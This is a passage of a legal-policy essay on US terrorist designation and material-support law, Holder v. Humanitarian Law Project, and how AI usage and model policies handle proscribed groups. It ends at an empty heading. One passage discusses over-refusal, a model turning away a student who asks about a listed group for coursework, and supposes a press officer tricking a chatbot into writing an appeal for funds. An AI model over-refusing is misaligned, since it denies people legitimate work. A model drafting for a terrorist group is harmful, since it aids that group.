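# Where informing about a proscribed group becomes assisting it in AI policy

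## Terrorist designation, material support and free speech law

Many governments keep official lists of organisations they regard as terrorist and make it a crime to help them. In the United States, that help can be teaching, advice or other work that consists entirely of words, as well as money or weapons. Chatbots write for almost anyone who asks, so the companies that run them need rules for what a chatbot should write about a listed group and what, if anything, it should write for one.

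The United States listed Hezbollah, the Lebanese party and militia, as a foreign terrorist organisation in 1997. A student might ask a chatbot what Hezbollah wants, while a member might ask it to draft the group's next appeal for funds. The two responses may overlap considerably, since an appeal for funds explains what the group wants and a careful answer to the student may quote one. The student breaks no American law, but a person who knowingly drafted the appeal for Hezbollah would risk up to 20 years in prison. The cases differ in who receives the text and on what terms, which someone who saw only the two responses could easily miss.

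### Designation and its consequences

A proscribed group is an organisation that a government has listed as terrorist, so dealings with it carry legal penalties. Americans usually call the listing "designation", and the British call it "proscription". The United States keeps several lists for different purposes, and the one that matters for material support is the State Department's list of foreign terrorist organizations (FTOs).

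Under Title 8 of the U.S. Code (*Aliens and Nationality*), the Secretary of State may designate an organisation after finding that it is foreign, that it engages in terrorism or retains the capability and intent to do so, and that its terrorism threatens the security of US nationals or the United States. The last criterion is broad because Congress defined national security to include foreign relations and economic interests as well as defence. The Secretary gives congressional leaders seven days' classified notice, then publishes the designation in the Federal Register, and the criminal penalties apply from publication.

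*The Foreign Terrorist Organization (FTO) List* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) describes the legal consequences of designating a group. Anyone under US jurisdiction who knowingly gives the group material support commits a federal crime. Members who are not US nationals cannot enter the country, and in some circumstances the government can deport those already there. The Treasury may order American banks to block transactions in the group's assets. None of these consequences applies to talking about the group.

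A designated group has 30 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to set the designation aside, and the government may show the judges classified evidence that the group never sees. After two years the group may also petition the Secretary, who must in any case review every designation at least once every five years. The statute bars a defendant on trial for helping the group from arguing that the designation was invalid, so someone deciding whether to help a group has to go by the list as it stands at the time.

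The US list of foreign terrorist organizations changes over time. Ansar Allah, the Yemeni movement better known as the Houthis, was added in January 2021, removed four weeks later and added again in March 2025. The Congressional Research Service counted 81 groups on the list in September 2025. The National Counterterrorism Center's *FTO Logos and Emblems, as of July 2026* (2026), a chart for recognising the groups' insignia, includes eighteen that are new since June 2025. Drug cartels and gangs account for much of the recent growth. María Verza reported in *Trump list of US-designated 'foreign terrorist organizations' in Latin America* that the administration had designated 22 criminal groups from Latin America and the Caribbean by November 2026, a use of the list that not everyone accepts.

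### Two statutes

Congress passed the first material-support statute, 18 U.S.C. 2339A, in 1994 and the second, 18 U.S.C. 2339B, in 1996. The two statutes use the same definition of material support but differ in most other respects.

| | Section 2339A | Section 2339B |
|---|---|---|
| Where the support goes | To one of a list of serious federal crimes, or to concealing an escape afterwards | To an FTO, for any purpose |
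| What the helper must know | That the support is for such a crime (intending this also suffices) | That the group is an FTO, or that it engages or has engaged in terrorism |
| Is a designated group necessary? | No | Yes |
| Maximum prison term | 15 years, or life if anyone dies as a result | 20 years, or life if anyone dies as a result |

Section 2339A, in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, covers support for particular crimes, among them destroying aircraft and using biological or chemical weapons. A chemist who advises a lone attacker on a poison, knowing how the attacker plans to use it, commits the offence even if neither has had contact with a terrorist group. Because the wording is "knowing or intending", the chemist need not want the attack to succeed.

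Section 2339B of the U.S. Code, *Providing material support or resources to designated foreign terrorist organizations*, does not require the support to be linked to any crime. A prosecutor must show that the defendant knowingly gave support to a foreign terrorist organization (FTO) and knew at least one of three things about it: that the government had designated it, that it engaged or had engaged in "terrorist activity" as immigration law defines the term, or that it engaged or had engaged in "terrorism" under a separate foreign-relations statute. The group must be a designated FTO, but the defendant need not have known that it was. Summaries sometimes describe the offence too narrowly. In *The Long Online Shadow of the Material Support Law*, the Stanford law professor Evelyn Douek writes that the defendant must know of the designation, but under the statute it is also enough to know of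 the group's terrorist activity or terrorism.

Under Section 2339B, the prosecutor does not have to prove that the defendant wished to do harm. This feature causes most of the trouble with the statute, and Congress chose it deliberately. Its findings in the 1996 Act describe foreign terrorist groups as so tainted by their criminal conduct that "any contribution to such an organization facilitates ...". On that view, it does not matter that the Hezbollah appeal is for a clinic. The law professor Robert Chesney, in *The Supreme Court, Material Support, and the Lasting Impact of Holder*, compares the statute to a trade embargo against a hostile state, which applies whatever the buyer wants the goods for. He adds that the statute has a second purpose, which is less often admitted. Because the offence is easy to charge, prosecutors can use it to imprison people whom they believe to be dangerous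 but cannot connect to a plot. They rarely used the statute before the attacks of September 2001 and have used it frequently since.

### What material support includes

The shared definition starts very wide, with "any property, tangible or intangible, or service". Most of the examples that follow are predictable, such as money, lodging, safehouses, false documents, weapons, explosives and transport. But some forms of support can consist entirely of language, and these are the ones relevant to a chatbot.

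Training is one form of material support, and since 2004 the statute has defined it as teaching designed to impart "a specific skill, as opposed to general knowledge". A bookkeeping course for Hezbollah's treasurers would seem to be training, but a talk to them on the history of Lebanon would not. Expert advice or assistance, which Congress added in 2001, is defined by the source of the advice, which must be "derived from scientific, technical or other specialized knowledge". The same history talk could therefore count as expert advice if a professional historian gave it as advice to the group, because the historian would be drawing on specialised knowledge and the exemption for general knowledge appears only in the definition of training.

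The "personnel" a helper provides can include the helper. Congress narrowed this term in 2004, so a prosecution for providing personnel now requires that someone work under the group's "direction or control" or help to run it. People who act "entirely independently" to advance the group's goals are excluded. Congress left "service" undefined, but the Supreme Court has since read it, as Chesney explains, to require the helper to coordinate the activity with the group. Drafting Hezbollah's appeal at its request is therefore a service, while writing a newspaper column that urges readers to sympathise with Hezbollah, without any contact with the group, is not.

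The law has few exceptions. Medicine and religious materials do not count as material support. The original 1994 statute had a broader exception for humanitarian assistance to people not directly involved in the crimes, but Congress replaced it with the present wording in 1996, and food, blankets and tents have had no exemption since. The Secretary of State, with the Attorney General's agreement, can also approve training, expert advice or personnel for a foreign terrorist organization in advance, provided that the group could not use the help for terrorist activity. Section 2339B also bars any application that would abridge First Amendment rights, but this settles little because the section does not define those rights.

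### The free speech baseline

The First Amendment forbids the government to abridge freedom of speech, and courts have worked out how it applies to dangerous groups largely in cases about communists and racists. In 1927 the Supreme Court upheld Anita Whitney's conviction for her work with the Communist Labor Party. It overruled that decision in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), which concerned a Ku Klux Klan leader whom Ohio had convicted over speeches at a rally. Under the *Brandenburg* test, the government may punish someone for advocating violence or lawbreaking only if the speech is "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and is likely to produce it. A speaker who urges an angry crowd outside an embassy to burn it down immediately can meet both conditions. An essay arguing that Hezbollah's armed struggle is just does not, even if it persuades many readers, because no lawless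 action is imminent.

Another line of cases protects association. The Court held in *De Jonge v. Oregon* (1937), which Douek quotes, that "peaceable assembly for lawful discussion cannot be made a crime". In *Scales v. United States* (1961), it allowed the government to punish membership of a group with criminal aims only if the member was active and meant to further those aims. That requirement is in tension with the rule on personnel, under which people can commit the offence by placing themselves under an FTO's direction, whatever they intend. Chesney suggests that *Scales* seems to require proof of intent in such cases.

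Readers have rights as well. Congress had ordered the Post Office to hold "communist political propaganda" from abroad until the addressee returned a card asking for it. Corliss Lamont sued after someone mailed him a copy of the *Peking Review*. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Court struck down the scheme on the basis of the addressee's rights, without deciding whether a foreign publisher had any. The justices thought people would hesitate to put their names on a request for literature that the government had condemned. The decision matters for the student because it protects reading what a hostile organisation publishes about itself, and a fair answer to "what does Hezbollah want?" has to draw on that material.

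People can attract suspicion for conduct that the law does not punish. The National Counterterrorism Center advises that the logo of a listed foreign terrorist organization (FTO) on someone's device may help to show that the person supports the group "or consumes FTO messaging". That description could fit a postgraduate with a folder of Hezbollah videos as well as a supporter. Consuming the messaging is not an offence under Section 2339B, because the reader gives the group nothing, but a cautious student might well be unsure of that.

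Section 2339B can criminalize speech that would not count as incitement under *Brandenburg*. Advice to a terrorist group on how to petition the United Nations, for example, incites nobody. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the U.S. Supreme Court still allowed the government to treat such advice as a crime when the adviser gives it to a foreign terrorist organization (FTO). The ruling does not extend to independent advocacy.

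### Description, analysis, advocacy and coordinated assistance

With the law in view, the things that a person or a chatbot might write about a proscribed group fall into four categories.

- Description reports what the group is, does or says, including by quotation and translation, without endorsing it.
- Analysis explains why and how the group acts, at a level that gives understanding and not the ability to carry the act out.
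- Advocacy argues for the group, its cause or its methods, and is independent when the advocate is not working with the group or under its direction.
- Coordinated assistance is help, in words or deeds, that someone gives to the group, at its direction or in concert with it.

The list isn't quite a scale from harmless to criminal, because its categories differ in kind. Description, analysis and advocacy are kinds of content, which a reader can usually recognise on the page, while coordinated assistance is a relationship that can involve any content. A translation of a speech by Hezbollah's leader is description when a newspaper commissions it, but the same translation is coordinated assistance when Hezbollah's media office commissions it for distribution abroad.

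The contrast between understanding and ability, used to mark the boundary of analysis, resembles the statutory contrast between general knowledge and a specific skill, but the statutory version is hard to apply to a chatbot. Under Section 2339B, the statutory definition of training matters only when the recipient is a foreign terrorist organization (FTO). A rule for a chatbot has to cover explanations to everyone, including a lone attacker with no group, for whom Section 2339A is the closer model.

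### Criminal law, usage policy and model policy

Three kinds of rule apply to text about proscribed groups, and people often confuse them. Criminal law applies to people and companies, and the state enforces it after the event. A usage policy is a company's rules on what people may use its AI products for. Customers must follow it as a condition of service, and the usual penalty for breaking it is losing the account. A model policy sets out how the AI model should respond to a request, so it takes effect during the conversation, before anyone has used the answer.

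A company can lawfully forbid far more speech than the state can. The First Amendment constrains the government but, as Douek notes, does not limit what social media companies remove. By the same reasoning, an AI company could ban all praise of Hezbollah from its products, though Congress could not ban it from newspapers. AI companies also use the phrase "material support" in their own rules, and a customer may assume it has its statutory meaning even though the company can define it differently.

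Prosecutors and AI models also work from very different evidence. A prosecutor under Section 2339B must prove what the defendant knew, and may have months of messages and bank records to draw on. A model usually has little beyond the conversation and cannot check whether a user belongs to Hezbollah, so a model policy has to rely on signs, such as a user who writes "our movement" or wants the text in the organisation's voice with payment details at the end. These signs can lead the model to assist the group or to refuse a harmless request, which is called over-refusal. For example, if the policy treats the group's name as a sufficient sign, the model will turn away a student who is asking about the group for coursework.

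Suppose a user asks for a university debate speech defending Hezbollah's refusal to disarm. Writing and delivering it is independent advocacy and falls well short of incitement, so American criminal law does not prohibit it. The company's usage policy may still prohibit it. The model policy might direct the model to write the speech, to write it with a note on the opposing case, or to decline, and the law does not require any one of these.

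Suppose that a Hezbollah press officer hides their job, describes the work as a class exercise and gets a chatbot to write a polished appeal for funds. The model may have complied fully with its policy, but the press officer has broken any usage policy that forbids helping terrorist groups. The officer has also very likely committed an offence under Section 2339B, even if they were in Beirut, because the statute covers conduct abroad that affects American commerce and offenders who later enter the United States.

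## What Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project decided

In June 2010, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* that American law can treat teaching a terrorist group how to settle its disputes peacefully as a serious crime. The decision is the main authority on when words alone count as material support, and it explains why the law separates independent advocacy from coordinated assistance.

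### The plaintiffs and the two groups

The Humanitarian Law Project was a human rights organisation with consultative status at the United Nations. It sued alongside its president, Ralph Fertig, a retired administrative law judge; Nagalingam Jeyalingam, a Tamil physician; and five nonprofits that served people of Tamil descent. All the plaintiffs were American citizens or organisations.

The plaintiffs wanted to work with two groups that the Secretary of State had designated in 1997. The Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) was fighting for a Kurdish state in south-eastern Turkey, in an insurgency that the State Department blamed for more than 22,000 deaths. The Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam (LTTE) sought a Tamil state in Sri Lanka. The LTTE had assassinated a Sri Lankan president, and its truck bomb at the Central Bank in Colombo killed 100 people in January 1996. But the trial court also found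 that both groups did political and humanitarian work, and the plaintiffs said they wanted to support only that work.

Some of this help was already under way when Congress passed the statute. According to the law professor David Cole, in *The First Amendment's Borders* (2012), the Humanitarian Law Project had taught the PKK to file human rights complaints at the United Nations and had assisted its peace overtures to the Turkish government. Cole represented the plaintiffs, and his article is the fullest statement of the case against the ruling. In 1998 the plaintiffs asked a federal court to declare that they could continue without fear of prosecution. By the time the case reached the U.S. Supreme Court, the government had charged about 150 people under Section 2339B, and it did not say that it would refrain from prosecuting the plaintiffs. The justices therefore agreed to rule before any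 of the plaintiffs had been arrested.

Fertig and his organisation proposed to train PKK members to use humanitarian and international law to resolve disputes, teach them to petition the United Nations for relief, and advocate politically for Kurds in Turkey. The Tamil plaintiffs had planned to help the LTTE claim aid after the 2004 tsunami and negotiate a peace agreement, but after Sri Lanka defeated the LTTE militarily, only these plaintiffs' proposed advocacy for Tamils remained at issue. The plaintiffs had also wanted to give money, but they did not pursue that claim after the lower courts rejected it, so the remaining dispute concerned only speech with a lawful purpose.

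Congress kept changing the statute during the case. Lower courts repeatedly held that parts of the definition of material support were too vague. In December 2004, three days after an appeals court reheard the plaintiffs' case, Congress added the current definitions of training, expert advice and personnel.

### How the Court read the four terms

A criminal law is unconstitutionally vague if an ordinary person cannot tell what it forbids. The plaintiffs argued that the statute's terms "training", "expert advice or assistance", "personnel" and "service" were too vague. The Supreme Court considered each term only as it applied to the plaintiffs' own plans, on the principle that someone whose conduct a law clearly covers cannot complain that it might be vague as applied to others. All nine justices agreed that the statute was not unconstitutionally vague.

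The majority thought it obvious that teaching people to resolve disputes through international law is training, because it imparts a specific skill, and that advice on petitioning the United Nations draws on specialised knowledge. The plaintiffs had weakened their case by calling their plans "training" and "expert advice" throughout the lawsuit. When they asked whether a geography course would count as training, the Court replied that they did not propose to teach geography, so it never said where general knowledge ends and a specific skill begins.

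In interpreting "personnel", the majority relied on the exemption Congress wrote in 2004 for people who act entirely independently. "Service" was harder to interpret, and Congress had left it undefined. The government had argued that it covered any act done for a group's benefit, which could have included a sympathetic newspaper column. The Court preferred a narrower sense, close to the dictionary's "performance of work commanded or paid for by another". It noted that the statute forbids providing a service *to* an organisation, which implies some connection to it. It also reasoned that it would be odd for Congress to exempt independent activity under "personnel" and punish the same activity under "service".

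Under these readings, the statute does not cover independent advocacy. Fertig may join the PKK, publish a book praising it and lobby the United Nations for the Kurds. He may even speak to PKK members, provided that he gives them only general knowledge. If he teaches or advises the group, whether he commits a crime depends on what he says. The content hardly matters when he works for the group, and even the simplest leaflet can be a service if he writes it on the group's instructions.

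The plaintiffs also argued from the text that, when the support consisted of speech, the Court should require proof that the helper intended to further the group's crimes. The majority refused because Congress had written such a requirement into Section 2339A but left it out of Section 2339B, both in 1996 and when it revisited the wording in 2004. The Court had insisted on such intent in *Scales*, but that case concerned a law against membership, which Section 2339B does not punish.

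### The standard of review

American courts apply intermediate scrutiny to laws that aim at conduct and burden speech only incidentally, and these laws often survive it. When a law restricts speech because of what it communicates, courts usually apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the restriction is necessary to serve a compelling interest and narrowly tailored to it.

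The Supreme Court rejected both the government's claim that Section 2339B regulated conduct and the plaintiffs' claim that it banned pure political speech. Whether Fertig could lawfully speak to the PKK depended on what he said, so the law regulated speech based on its content and had to meet "a more demanding standard" than the government wanted. Chief Justice Roberts's opinion never used the words "strict scrutiny", although Cole notes that the precedents it relied on had applied that standard.

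Everyone agreed that preventing terrorism was a compelling interest, but they disagreed about whether stopping this particular teaching served it. The majority gave several reasons for thinking it did, some better than others.

### Freed resources

The majority reasoned that any help to a group frees its other resources for violence. If a donor pays for an LTTE clinic, the LTTE can spend the clinic's budget on explosives. Kenneth McKune, a State Department official, said in an affidavit that terrorist groups keep no reliable barrier between their charitable and military funds. The majority then extended the argument from money to teaching. The PKK might use its new skill in negotiation to buy time after a setback and prepare new attacks, and the "relief" it learned to seek from the United Nations might include money.

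Justice Breyer, in dissent, accepted that money, food and even computer training could be diverted to violence, but he could not see how a lesson in petitioning the United Nations could be. McKune's affidavit was about funds, financing and goods, whereas the relief the plaintiffs had in mind was recognition under the Geneva Conventions, which involved no money. The majority's evidence that the PKK might exploit peace talks was one book, which apparently reported only that the PKK had once suspended its armed struggle and later resumed it. Cole adds that nobody had shown that the PKK spent anything on human rights advocacy, and without such spending, outside help would not free up any money.

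The majority answered in a footnote that help with a group's lawful activities makes it easier for the group to attract funds and goods. That may be true, but it is a separate argument about reputation. *Advising Terrorism* (Margulies, 2011) offers a better reply, describing the ruling as an effort to curb such groups' "human capital". A group that has learned to negotiate keeps the skill, and the teacher can't control how it is used. For example, the majority noted that the United Nations had to close a Kurdish refugee camp in northern Iraq after the PKK took control of it. Knowing how the UN worked could have helped the PKK do that.

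The majority also compared the case to the Second World War, when Congress could surely have stopped Americans from training the Japanese government in international dispute resolution. The example shows that harmless lessons can become objectionable because of who is learning. It is less clear that a group at war with Turkey is comparable to a state at war with the United States.

The argument is strong for money and for skills that a group could readily use for violence or fundraising, but for lessons in human rights law it depends on a series of guesses. Breyer was right that the same guesses could justify banning almost any subject, since some student might always misuse what he learns.

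### Legitimacy

The majority also said that support lends a group legitimacy, which makes it easier for the group to survive, recruit and raise money, and that this leads to more attacks. This reasoning applies whatever the helper teaches, because a respected American organisation may improve the PKK's standing by running any workshop for it.

Breyer objected that the legitimacy argument has "no natural stopping place". Speech on behalf of a group often helps to legitimise it, and independent praise probably does so more effectively than praise the group has arranged, because an independent speaker is more credible. If legitimising a group were enough reason to ban speech, Congress could also ban an independent newspaper column supporting the group, which the majority was unwilling to say.

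The Communist Party cases are also hard to reconcile with the Court's argument about legitimacy. Congress had found that the American party belonged to a world movement that used espionage, sabotage and terrorism, but the Court still protected people who joined it for its peaceful activities. Their membership must have lent the party some respectability. Cole also raises the more basic objection that a government trying to stop people from making a group look legitimate is trying to suppress a point of view, which is ordinarily a reason to strike a law down.

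The majority replied that Congress had set a limit, since the statute covers only support that people coordinate with the group or provide at its direction. That doesn't explain why the harm from legitimacy should stop at the same point. Cole himself suggests a more promising answer on the Communist cases. The American Communist Party was part of the country's own politics and the PKK was not, and he doubts that the Court of the 1960s would necessarily have protected membership of the Soviet party.

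That answer limits the damage to earlier law but does not fix the argument. Of the majority's reasons for banning peaceful help, the claim that it lends a group legitimacy would do the most harm if applied consistently, because it would also require banning independent advocacy and perhaps some sympathetic description.

### Relations with allies

American help for a foreign armed group can anger the country that the group is attacking. The majority thought that Turkey, a NATO member, would react sharply to Americans training the PKK, even if the training concerned peaceful activities. Since preventing terrorism requires cooperation between governments, straining these relationships would make attacks more likely.

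Breyer was willing to defer to the government about relations with Turkey, but he denied that a foreign government's displeasure could determine whether Americans may speak. Cole cites *Boos v. Barry* (1988), in which the Court struck down a ban on displaying signs near embassies if the signs would bring a foreign government into disrepute, even though the government had argued that it needed to avoid friction abroad.

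In the majority's defence, an ally has better grounds to complain about training, which might help an armed group, than about a protest sign, which does not. The Court had also upheld restrictions on travel to Cuba, although these made it harder for Americans to learn about the country. But the point about allies cannot justify much by itself. Turkey might be just as angry about a bestselling American book defending the PKK, and the First Amendment protects such a book. Cole concludes that the point can only support the statute's main purpose of preventing attacks, which seems the most sensible reading.

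### Deference to Congress and the Executive

These reasons are claims of fact, and the evidence for them was thin. The majority relied on the 1996 finding that "any contribution" to such a group facilitates its crimes, on McKune's affidavit and on its own inferences. It argued that judges are badly placed to assess foreign threats because information is hard to get and the dangers change, and that a law meant to prevent attacks cannot depend on proof that a particular lesson led to one. The government therefore did not have "to conclusively link all the pieces in the puzzle". The majority said it was deferring to the government only on the facts, not on the meaning of the First Amendment.

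Breyer replied that there was no factual judgment about these activities to defer to, because nothing showed that Congress had considered whether teaching human rights law leads to terrorism. In the 1996 debates, the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee had said the bill covered support for the "terrorist functions" of foreign groups. Cole quotes a stronger statement from a House report, that the statute would not affect anyone's right to "think, speak, or opine in concert with, or on behalf of" a designated organisation.

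Cole also objects that the finding covered a class of groups that nobody had yet identified, whereas Congress had held hearings about the Communist Party before it legislated. Some of the majority's reasons, such as the danger that groups would use peace talks as a delaying tactic, had not come from the government. He thinks the justices should have sent the case back for evidence once they decided a more demanding standard applied.

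The best reply is that Congress could have exempted peaceful instruction when it rewrote the definitions in 2004, after courts had been discussing the plaintiffs' plans for six years. Instead, it kept "training" and "expert advice" and added "service" to the list. This is decent evidence that lawmakers were content to forbid such teaching, despite the assurances in the House report. But it doesn't show that the teaching causes violence, and the majority took a good deal on trust on that question.

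In *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court described *Humanitarian Law Project* as the only First Amendment case in which it had held that a law satisfied strict scrutiny. It called that use of the test unusual because of the deference involved, so the reasoning may not carry over to other restrictions on speech.

### The limit to coordinated speech

The majority's final reason was that the ban is narrow. It covers a limited number of foreign groups, which can challenge their designation in court, and, "most importantly", it restricts only what people direct to those groups or coordinate with them.

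Breyer thought that permission to teach independently gave the plaintiffs very little, because nobody can run a class for a group without arranging it with the group. He also considered coordination a form of association, which the First Amendment protects in its own right. He expected people who could not tell how much contact was too much to avoid lawful advocacy as well. Cole similarly argues that an opinion piece by two writers deserves no less protection than a piece by one, and that speech people produce together should be doubly protected, as speech and as association.

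The majority said little about freedom of association beyond observing that the statute does not forbid membership. Cole finds this hollow because members who may not pay dues, volunteer or speak in concert with their organisation can do little more than belong to it in name.

Campaign finance law may give the majority some support. There too, the government may restrict spending that a supporter coordinates with a candidate even when it could not restrict the same spending by someone acting alone. Coordination makes help more valuable because the recipient can choose what it gets and when. Cole answers that the campaign rules limit only money, set a ceiling where Section 2339B imposes a ban, and let people volunteer as much time as they like. He is right about these differences, but coordination still makes help more valuable, since a press release that the PKK has commissioned will usually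 suit its needs better than an essay an admirer writes independently.

Cole concedes much of the practical case for distinguishing coordinated from independent advocacy. To punish independent advocacy, officials would have to read each article and decide whether it somehow helped a terrorist group, which would frighten many more writers than the present rule. Whether the writer was working with the group is a more definite thing to prove. The distinction is easier to defend as a limit on what officials may punish than as a measure of how much harm the speech does. That matters for anyone who borrows it, because an independent leaflet may do more harm than a coordinated one.

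### Breyer's alternative

The dissenters would have kept the statute but read it more narrowly. Under Breyer's reading, when the support consists of speech or association, the government must prove that the defendant intended to help the group's terrorism or knew that the support was significantly likely to help it. Knowing that the speech might make the group look respectable would not be enough. Breyer argued that the word "material" allowed this reading because it can mean "of real importance", and that the support must be important to the group's terrorist aims.

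Under Breyer's reading, Fertig could teach his class. An accountant who showed the PKK how to conceal funds for attacks would not be protected, because he would know what the lesson was for. The majority objected that Breyer was reading into the statute a mental element that Congress had used in Section 2339A but omitted here. The majority's reading of the text is more natural, but Breyer's test matches the danger more closely because it depends on what the help is likely to be used for as well as who receives it.

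### How much contact makes speech coordinated

The plaintiffs asked the Supreme Court what would turn their advocacy into a service. They asked whether communicating with any member would be enough or only with a leader, whether there had to be a contract, and whether dealing with the group through an intermediary would count. The Court declined to answer, saying that the plaintiffs had described their advocacy too generally and that small differences of fact could decide whether someone had committed a crime. Justice Breyer disagreed, saying the record described the publications and speeches in detail, and would have sent the question back to the lower courts.

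The Court upheld the ban on training the PKK in international law and teaching it to petition the United Nations. It also read the statute as covering advocacy at a group's direction, but did not decide whether Congress may constitutionally punish that advocacy. Someone who writes a speech for the PKK at its request is therefore covered by the text of Section 2339B, but could still raise a First Amendment defence that the justices have never considered.

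The rule clearly treats a columnist who has never dealt with the PKK as independent, but not a writer who takes its orders. It is less clear about a journalist who checks a sympathetic article with the group's press office, or an activist who agrees with a member on the date of a demonstration. The government read the ban broadly at the hearing, arguing that a lawyer hired by a designated group could not lawfully file a supporting brief for it, even in the Supreme Court. Cole believes the ban also covered former senior American officials who campaigned to have an Iranian group taken off the list, because they coordinated with one of its leaders.

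Later courts have decided individual cases without settling how much contact is required. In 2013 the First Circuit upheld Tarek Mehanna's conviction because of a trip to Yemen, so it did not have to decide whether his translations of jihadist texts were a service. In 2024 the Seventh Circuit upheld the conviction of Thomas Osadzinski, who had shared a program for copying Islamic State videos with people he took for members and supporters. After both rulings, the journalist still cannot know how many calls to the press office are too many. The uncertainty is worse with a chatbot, because a member can get a custom text from it without any human helper knowing about the contact.

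### Domestic groups

The majority said it was not suggesting that Congress could extend the ban to domestic organisations. That question soon came before the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, in *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. United States Department of the Treasury* (2012).

Al Haramain of Oregon was a Muslim charity based in Ashland. In 2004 the Treasury froze its assets and listed it as a "specially designated global terrorist" under an executive order. This procedure is separate from the State Department's and can apply to organisations within the United States. The order forbids providing services to anyone on the list. A local nonprofit, the Multicultural Association of Southern Oregon, had held events with the charity and wanted to join it in protesting against the designation. This time the plaintiffs specified their plans, proposing a joint press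 conference, a joint press release, demonstrations and public education.

The Ninth Circuit treated the charity as partly domestic and partly foreign, because it was an Oregon corporation with close ties to a worldwide organisation of the same name. It then considered how well each of the Supreme Court's reasons for the ban applied. The concern that support frees up a group's other resources carried very little weight, because the charity's own assets were frozen and there was no evidence that the wider organisation had spent anything on it since the freeze. The concern about straining relations with allies was also weak, because the United States could explain to them that it was permitting only advocacy, and only with a domestic branch.

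The argument about legitimacy was the hardest to dismiss. The judges accepted that it applied with almost equal force, but they saw little difference between the legitimacy a group gains from a coordinated campaign and what it gains from a vigorous independent one, which the law allows. This was a milder form of Breyer's objection, and here it helped decide the case. The court held that the association had a First Amendment right to the coordinated advocacy it proposed. The same judgment upheld the charity's designation, so the association won the right to hold a press conference with an organisation that remained lawfully on a terrorist list.

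Cole, who also represented these plaintiffs, gives general reasons for treating domestic groups differently. Citizens govern themselves partly through domestic organisations, and officials have more to gain from silencing them than from silencing foreigners. The government can also audit, prosecute and freeze the assets of a group within its territory, so it has less need to restrict what other people say in coordination with the group. The last reason is the strongest because it bears directly on whether a speech ban is necessary. It would be weaker for a domestic group with no bank account or office to search.

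The Department of Justice (2012) told Congress that it would not ask the Supreme Court to review the Ninth Circuit's decision, citing the case's particular facts and the unfinished state of the litigation. It said it would continue to defend the ban on services to people and organisations on the Treasury's list. The decision binds only the federal courts below the Ninth Circuit, and the Supreme Court has not decided whether the government may punish someone for speaking in coordination with a domestic group.

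## What AI companies' rules say and how their models behave

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adopts the phrase "material support" in its usage policy without defining it. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, covers violent extremism in its model policy, where the main test is whether a text praises or aids an extremist cause. Anthropic's rule therefore depends largely on who receives the help, as Section 2339B does, and OpenAI's largely on the text itself.

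### Anthropic's rule on material support

Anthropic revises its usage policy about once a year. The *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced the current version in October, and it took effect on 12 November. The section of the *Usage Policy* on violence and hateful behaviour forbids customers to use Claude to "provide material support for organizations or individuals associated with" violent extremism, terrorism or hateful behaviour. This rule has little in common with the statute beyond the phrase "material support".

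| | Section 2339B | Anthropic's usage policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the support | A designated foreign organisation | Any organisation or individual "associated with" violent extremism, terrorism or hateful behaviour |
| How a person can check who is covered | A public list | No list |
| What the helper must know | That the group is designated, or that it engages or has engaged in terrorism | Nothing stated |
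| What counts as support | A long statutory definition | No definition |
| Exemptions | Medicine, religious materials, entirely independent activity | None stated in this section |
| Penalty | Up to 20 years in prison, or life if anyone dies | A warning, or a restricted, suspended or closed account |

The words "associated with" make Anthropic's rule much broader than Section 2339B, which concerns help to an organisation. If a member of Hezbollah asks a neighbour to help him write to his landlord about a leaking roof, the neighbour probably has not helped Hezbollah. But under Anthropic's wording the member is an individual associated with terrorism, so using Claude for the letter could break the rule. So could using it to write a CV for someone who left the group ten years ago, if past membership counts as association. It's hard to believe that Anthropic wants to prevent either.

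The term "hateful behaviour" widens the rule further. An American racist club that only marches and publishes is not a foreign terrorist organization, so a volunteer can write its membership leaflet without risk under Section 2339B. Anthropic forbids using Claude to write that leaflet. Congress would have great difficulty passing a similar ban, but many people would think a company was right to refuse the club as a customer.

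Having no list has an advantage. A company rule that tracked the American list would have changed each time the Houthis were added or removed, although the movement stayed much the same. But without a list, customers can't look up whether a group is covered, and someone at the company, or the model itself, has to judge.

Anthropic's rule also has no knowledge requirement. A freelance translator who unwittingly takes a job from a front for Hezbollah lacks the knowledge that Section 2339B requires, but has arguably broken Anthropic's rule. The omission is easier to defend in a usage policy than in a criminal law, because Anthropic can rarely find out what a customer knew. Losing an account is also a much smaller harm than prison, though still a real one for a translator who uses Claude for work every day.

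Anthropic does not define "material support", and no court settles the term's meaning for its readers, so they have to choose between the legal meaning and the ordinary one. If someone uses Claude to correct the spelling in a Hezbollah school's newsletter at the school's request, that is probably a service to the group under American law. In ordinary English it is hardly "material" support, because it makes so little difference. Justice Breyer relied on much the same ordinary sense in his dissent in *Humanitarian Law Project*, but the majority rejected his reading.

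Whichever meaning Anthropic intended, the rule covers what the customer does with Claude. A student who asks Claude what Hezbollah wants and hands in an essay has provided nothing to Hezbollah. Description, analysis and independent advocacy therefore seem to fall outside the ban on material support. Advocacy can still fall under a separate ban on using Claude to "incite, facilitate, or promote" violent extremism or terrorism, which applies whether or not the customer has any contact with a group. A pamphlet urging readers to admire suicide bombers clearly promotes terrorism. It is less clear whether a debate speech defending Hezbollah's refusal to disarm does, because a speaker can defend a group's political position without recommending its attacks, and Anthropic does not say where promotion begins.

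Anthropic's policy also forbids customers to break the laws of their own jurisdiction, so an American who uses Claude to commit an offence under Section 2339B would violate the policy even without its separate ban on material support. That ban matters mainly for help that is lawful where the customer lives, such as writing for the racist club, or writing for a proscribed group while living in a country that has not proscribed it.

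Anthropic's section on violence has no exception for research or journalism, although other sections have exceptions. The ban on surveillance exempts journalism, the cybersecurity rules exempt authorised research, and the rules on impersonation exempt clearly disclosed parody. A scholar who quotes a Hezbollah sermon to explain it isn't promoting terrorism and needs no exception, so the omission shouldn't be read as deliberate, as it might be in a statute. An explicit exception would still help scholars who need to know before starting work that it is allowed.

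Anthropic says that its automatic safeguards can make mistakes and that a block "does not by itself indicate a violation". It offers adjusted safeguards to verified users in some fields, but the programmes it names are for cybersecurity and the life sciences, so a terrorism researcher has no obvious equivalent to apply to. Government customers may be better placed, because Anthropic can negotiate different restrictions in their contracts.

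### What changed after 2024

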